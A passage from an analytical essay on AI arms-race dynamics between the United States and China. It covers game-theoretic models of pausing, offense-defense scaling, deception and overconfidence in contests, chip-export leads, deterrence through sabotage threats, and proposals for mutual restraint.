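| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

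If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so the states will pause at a lower level of danger. Roussel and colleagues also find that greater uncertainty makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be confident that it would gain from racing. Both findings suggest that evidence against a decisive advantage should make a race less intense.

The results for unequal rivals are less comforting. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the harm of losing control is twice the benefit of winning. The leader then pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The trailing state races because cutting corners is its only good chance of overtaking.

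*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy dangerous technologies, finds instead that weak laggards usually hold off on deployment until they catch up. A laggard risks deploying early when it is close behind and very hostile. The models differ in many details, so neither can be used to predict what China would do. Together, they show that a large American lead doesn't reliably discourage a rival.

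### What happens as both sides keep investing

A race also changes how easy it is to attack, even if neither side gets ahead. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses contest functions to model what happens when attacker and defender increase their forces together. In several kinds of conflict, it finds that this growth first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

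In their model of an invasion, a front has ten roads, and at most 10,000 troops can fight on each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly. The attacker fills as many roads as he can and loses two soldiers for every defender on those roads. The table shows how many attackers break through when the two armies are the same size.

| Troops on each side | Defenders on each road | Roads attacked | Attackers who break through |
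|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

As forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because only he can concentrate his troops. But each road can carry only so many troops, so the defender eventually has enough on every road.

Software works in much the same way. If a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find 10 at random, about nine of the attacker's flaws will still work. If each finds 50, as in the example in the previous section, about 25 will work. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, and if both find all 100, none will work. So a race to find flaws could make attacks easier for some years before it makes them harder.

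Missile defence seems to be an exception. If each interceptor works 80% of the time, 100 interceptors let through 20 of 100 attacking missiles, and 1,000 interceptors let through 200 of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path to the target, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think drones might do better, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several enemies in turn.

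Deception delays the point at which the defender becomes safe. If the attacker can make 20 roads look plausible instead of ten, two armies of 50,000 no longer produce a stalemate, because the defender has only 2,500 troops on each road and half of the attackers get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings as an example. With much larger armies on both sides, the Germans might have held every beach they thought likely.

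Analysts who can cut the list from 20 roads back to ten would restore the stalemate, which fits Kahn's view that intelligence matters most to the defender. More analytic compute on both sides could therefore make an invasion harder and a race less alarming. But it could equally help an attacker find the least-defended road, a possibility the model excludes by assuming that the defender's forces are spread evenly.

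Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid firm conclusions about arms races, partly because scholars disagree about whether war is more likely when attacking is easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states do best when defence is strong and worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because states must then pay for large forces to deter attacks and any wars that break out are big. If AI moves a conflict from easy attack to strong defence, the years in between could be the most expensive.

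### What deception does to each side's estimates

Decoys and false stories make a rival's lead harder to use. If that lowers *m* from 1 to 0.5, each side in the earlier example spends $50 billion instead of $100 billion. But this drop in spending depends on both sides knowing how little a lead is worth, and deception also hides how strong each side is.

AI makes strength easy to hide. Satellites can photograph data centres and their power supplies, so a government can roughly estimate how many chips its rival has, but they can't photograph its algorithms. If the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a government that misjudges its rival's methods by a year misjudges the number of AI analysts its rival can run by a factor of 13, which is larger than the seven-to-one American lead in chips. Chinese officials could overestimate American strength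 13-fold, and American officials could fail to notice that the United States had lost its lead.

Planners who can't tell how strong a rival is often prepare for the worst. Suppose two countries have 100 units each, each thinks the other could have 30% more than it estimates, and each buys enough to match that higher figure. Both go to 130 units, then 169, then about 220, and neither gets ahead, though neither wanted a race.

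In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". Satellite pictures helped bring the official American estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet long-range launchers by September 1961, and even that was too high. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so the lower estimate either came too late to stop the programme or had too little influence on it.

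Tullock's formula doesn't predict this behaviour. With *m* = 1 and a $400 billion prize, a country that thinks its rival is spending $200 billion instead of $100 billion should cut its own spending from $100 billion to $83 billion, because winning has become too expensive. But a defence ministry can rarely reason that way, because its job is to avoid losing and it gets no credit for deciding that the contest was a poor investment.

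Hidden strength can also make each side think it is ahead. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that overconfidence lowers spending between two rivals. If each thinks its effort counts for twice as much as it does, each spends about $89 billion instead of $100 billion. With three equally overconfident rivals, spending rises from $89 billion to $100 billion each. Overconfidence also brings more competitors into a contest, which could matter if other countries decide that AI has given them a chance.

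Lower spending is little comfort if confidence leads to war. Suppose the same two rivals dispute something worth $400 billion, and a war over it would cost each of them $60 billion. If both correctly put their chances of winning at 50%, each expects to gain $140 billion from fighting, so both would do better with any compromise that gives each side more than that. If each believes it has a two-thirds chance, each expects about $207 billion, and no compromise can give both sides that much because the total exceeds $400 billion. A secret advantage is particularly dangerous because revealing it to deter an attack would help the enemy counter it.

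A country can also bring on an attack by hiding its weakness. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator after his capture that he had left the world unsure about his weapons partly because he feared looking weak to Iran. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons he no longer had. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that AI powers could misread each other in a similar way, because a precaution in one country can look like aggression to another.

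Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when governments reveal more about their capabilities, the effect depends on how close the rivals are. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, but rivals who learn that they are close may compete harder and take more risks. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the result.

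Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, however. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that can slow down to avoid a shared disaster. If neither can see the other's new abilities until they are put to use, a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint would probably be hard to maintain in military AI, because armed forces have good reasons never to reveal what their systems can do.

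### Keeping a lead in computing

Americans who want to keep a lead in chips often point out how quickly the other parts of AI spread. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute, compares AI to the atomic bomb. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built one, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them. AI ideas cross borders in weeks or months, so by this reasoning a country should try to stay ahead in what it can keep from spreading, such as chips.

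Dotterrer counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 400 in China, and says the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese equivalents. But he calls these advantages "less decisive than they initially appear". In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, and China has more than twice as much electricity generating capacity as the United States. He concludes that the country that gets AI into service fastest will win, so he supports keeping the lead in chips but not relying on it.

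For this policy to make sense, the lead only has to improve the odds of winning a war, not decide it. If *m* is only 0.5, letting a lead shrink from 7:1 to 3:1 still lowers the leader's chance of winning from 73% to 63%. But computing power also has to be what limits a military's analysis, and in the Iran campaign it doesn't seem to have been. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, similarly argues that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

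### Deterring a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a more confrontational approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect any country that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage by its rivals, from cyber attacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat could deter countries from trying.

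Deterrence of this kind needs a much stronger premise, that a lead could be decisive and that both sides believe it could. A government might bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country if it expected to lose its independence otherwise, but it would be foolish to do so because it expected its rival's chance of winning to rise from 50% to 63%. If AI analysts bring only diminishing returns, a threat to attack isn't credible against a country that is only buying more of them.

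The policy also requires rivals to see and recognise a bid for dominance in time. New data centres are visible, but the same chips can do commercial, scientific or military work. A rival that gets ahead through better methods might not need new buildings. Worst-case planning is most dangerous under this policy because a mistaken estimate could lead to an attack on a data centre in ordinary use.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

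Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the main assumption behind an American race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. The assumption is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over everyone else. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up with their own projects, so no one gains a decisive advantage. But if it is clear early on that the American project will produce one, rivals have a strong reason to interfere before it succeeds, which could lead to war between great powers.

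Racing makes sense only in the narrow case where the advantage arrives too suddenly for rivals to match and they don't see it coming. A country could hope to bring this about by hiding its project, but its rivals would know that and have to suspect projects they couldn't see.

Katzke and Futerman take the assumption that a lead would be decisive from their opponents, so they don't have to prove it. Someone who rejects that assumption could still favour an ordinary competition in military AI, in which more compute brings somewhat better odds. Their argument has little force against Dotterrer, for example, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will rule the rest.

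Katzke and Futerman see an AI arms race as a trust problem in which each side would rather stop if it could be sure the other would too. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead brings very large benefits, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. The United States and China have at least agreed to talk, announcing in September 2026 a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

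A lead might even help with such an agreement. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), examines whether countries could detect cheating soon enough to react. A leader has more time to respond because a cheating follower first has to close the gap. But computing power keeps growing while an agreement is in force, and in the paper's calculations the response time is shorter after two years than at the start.
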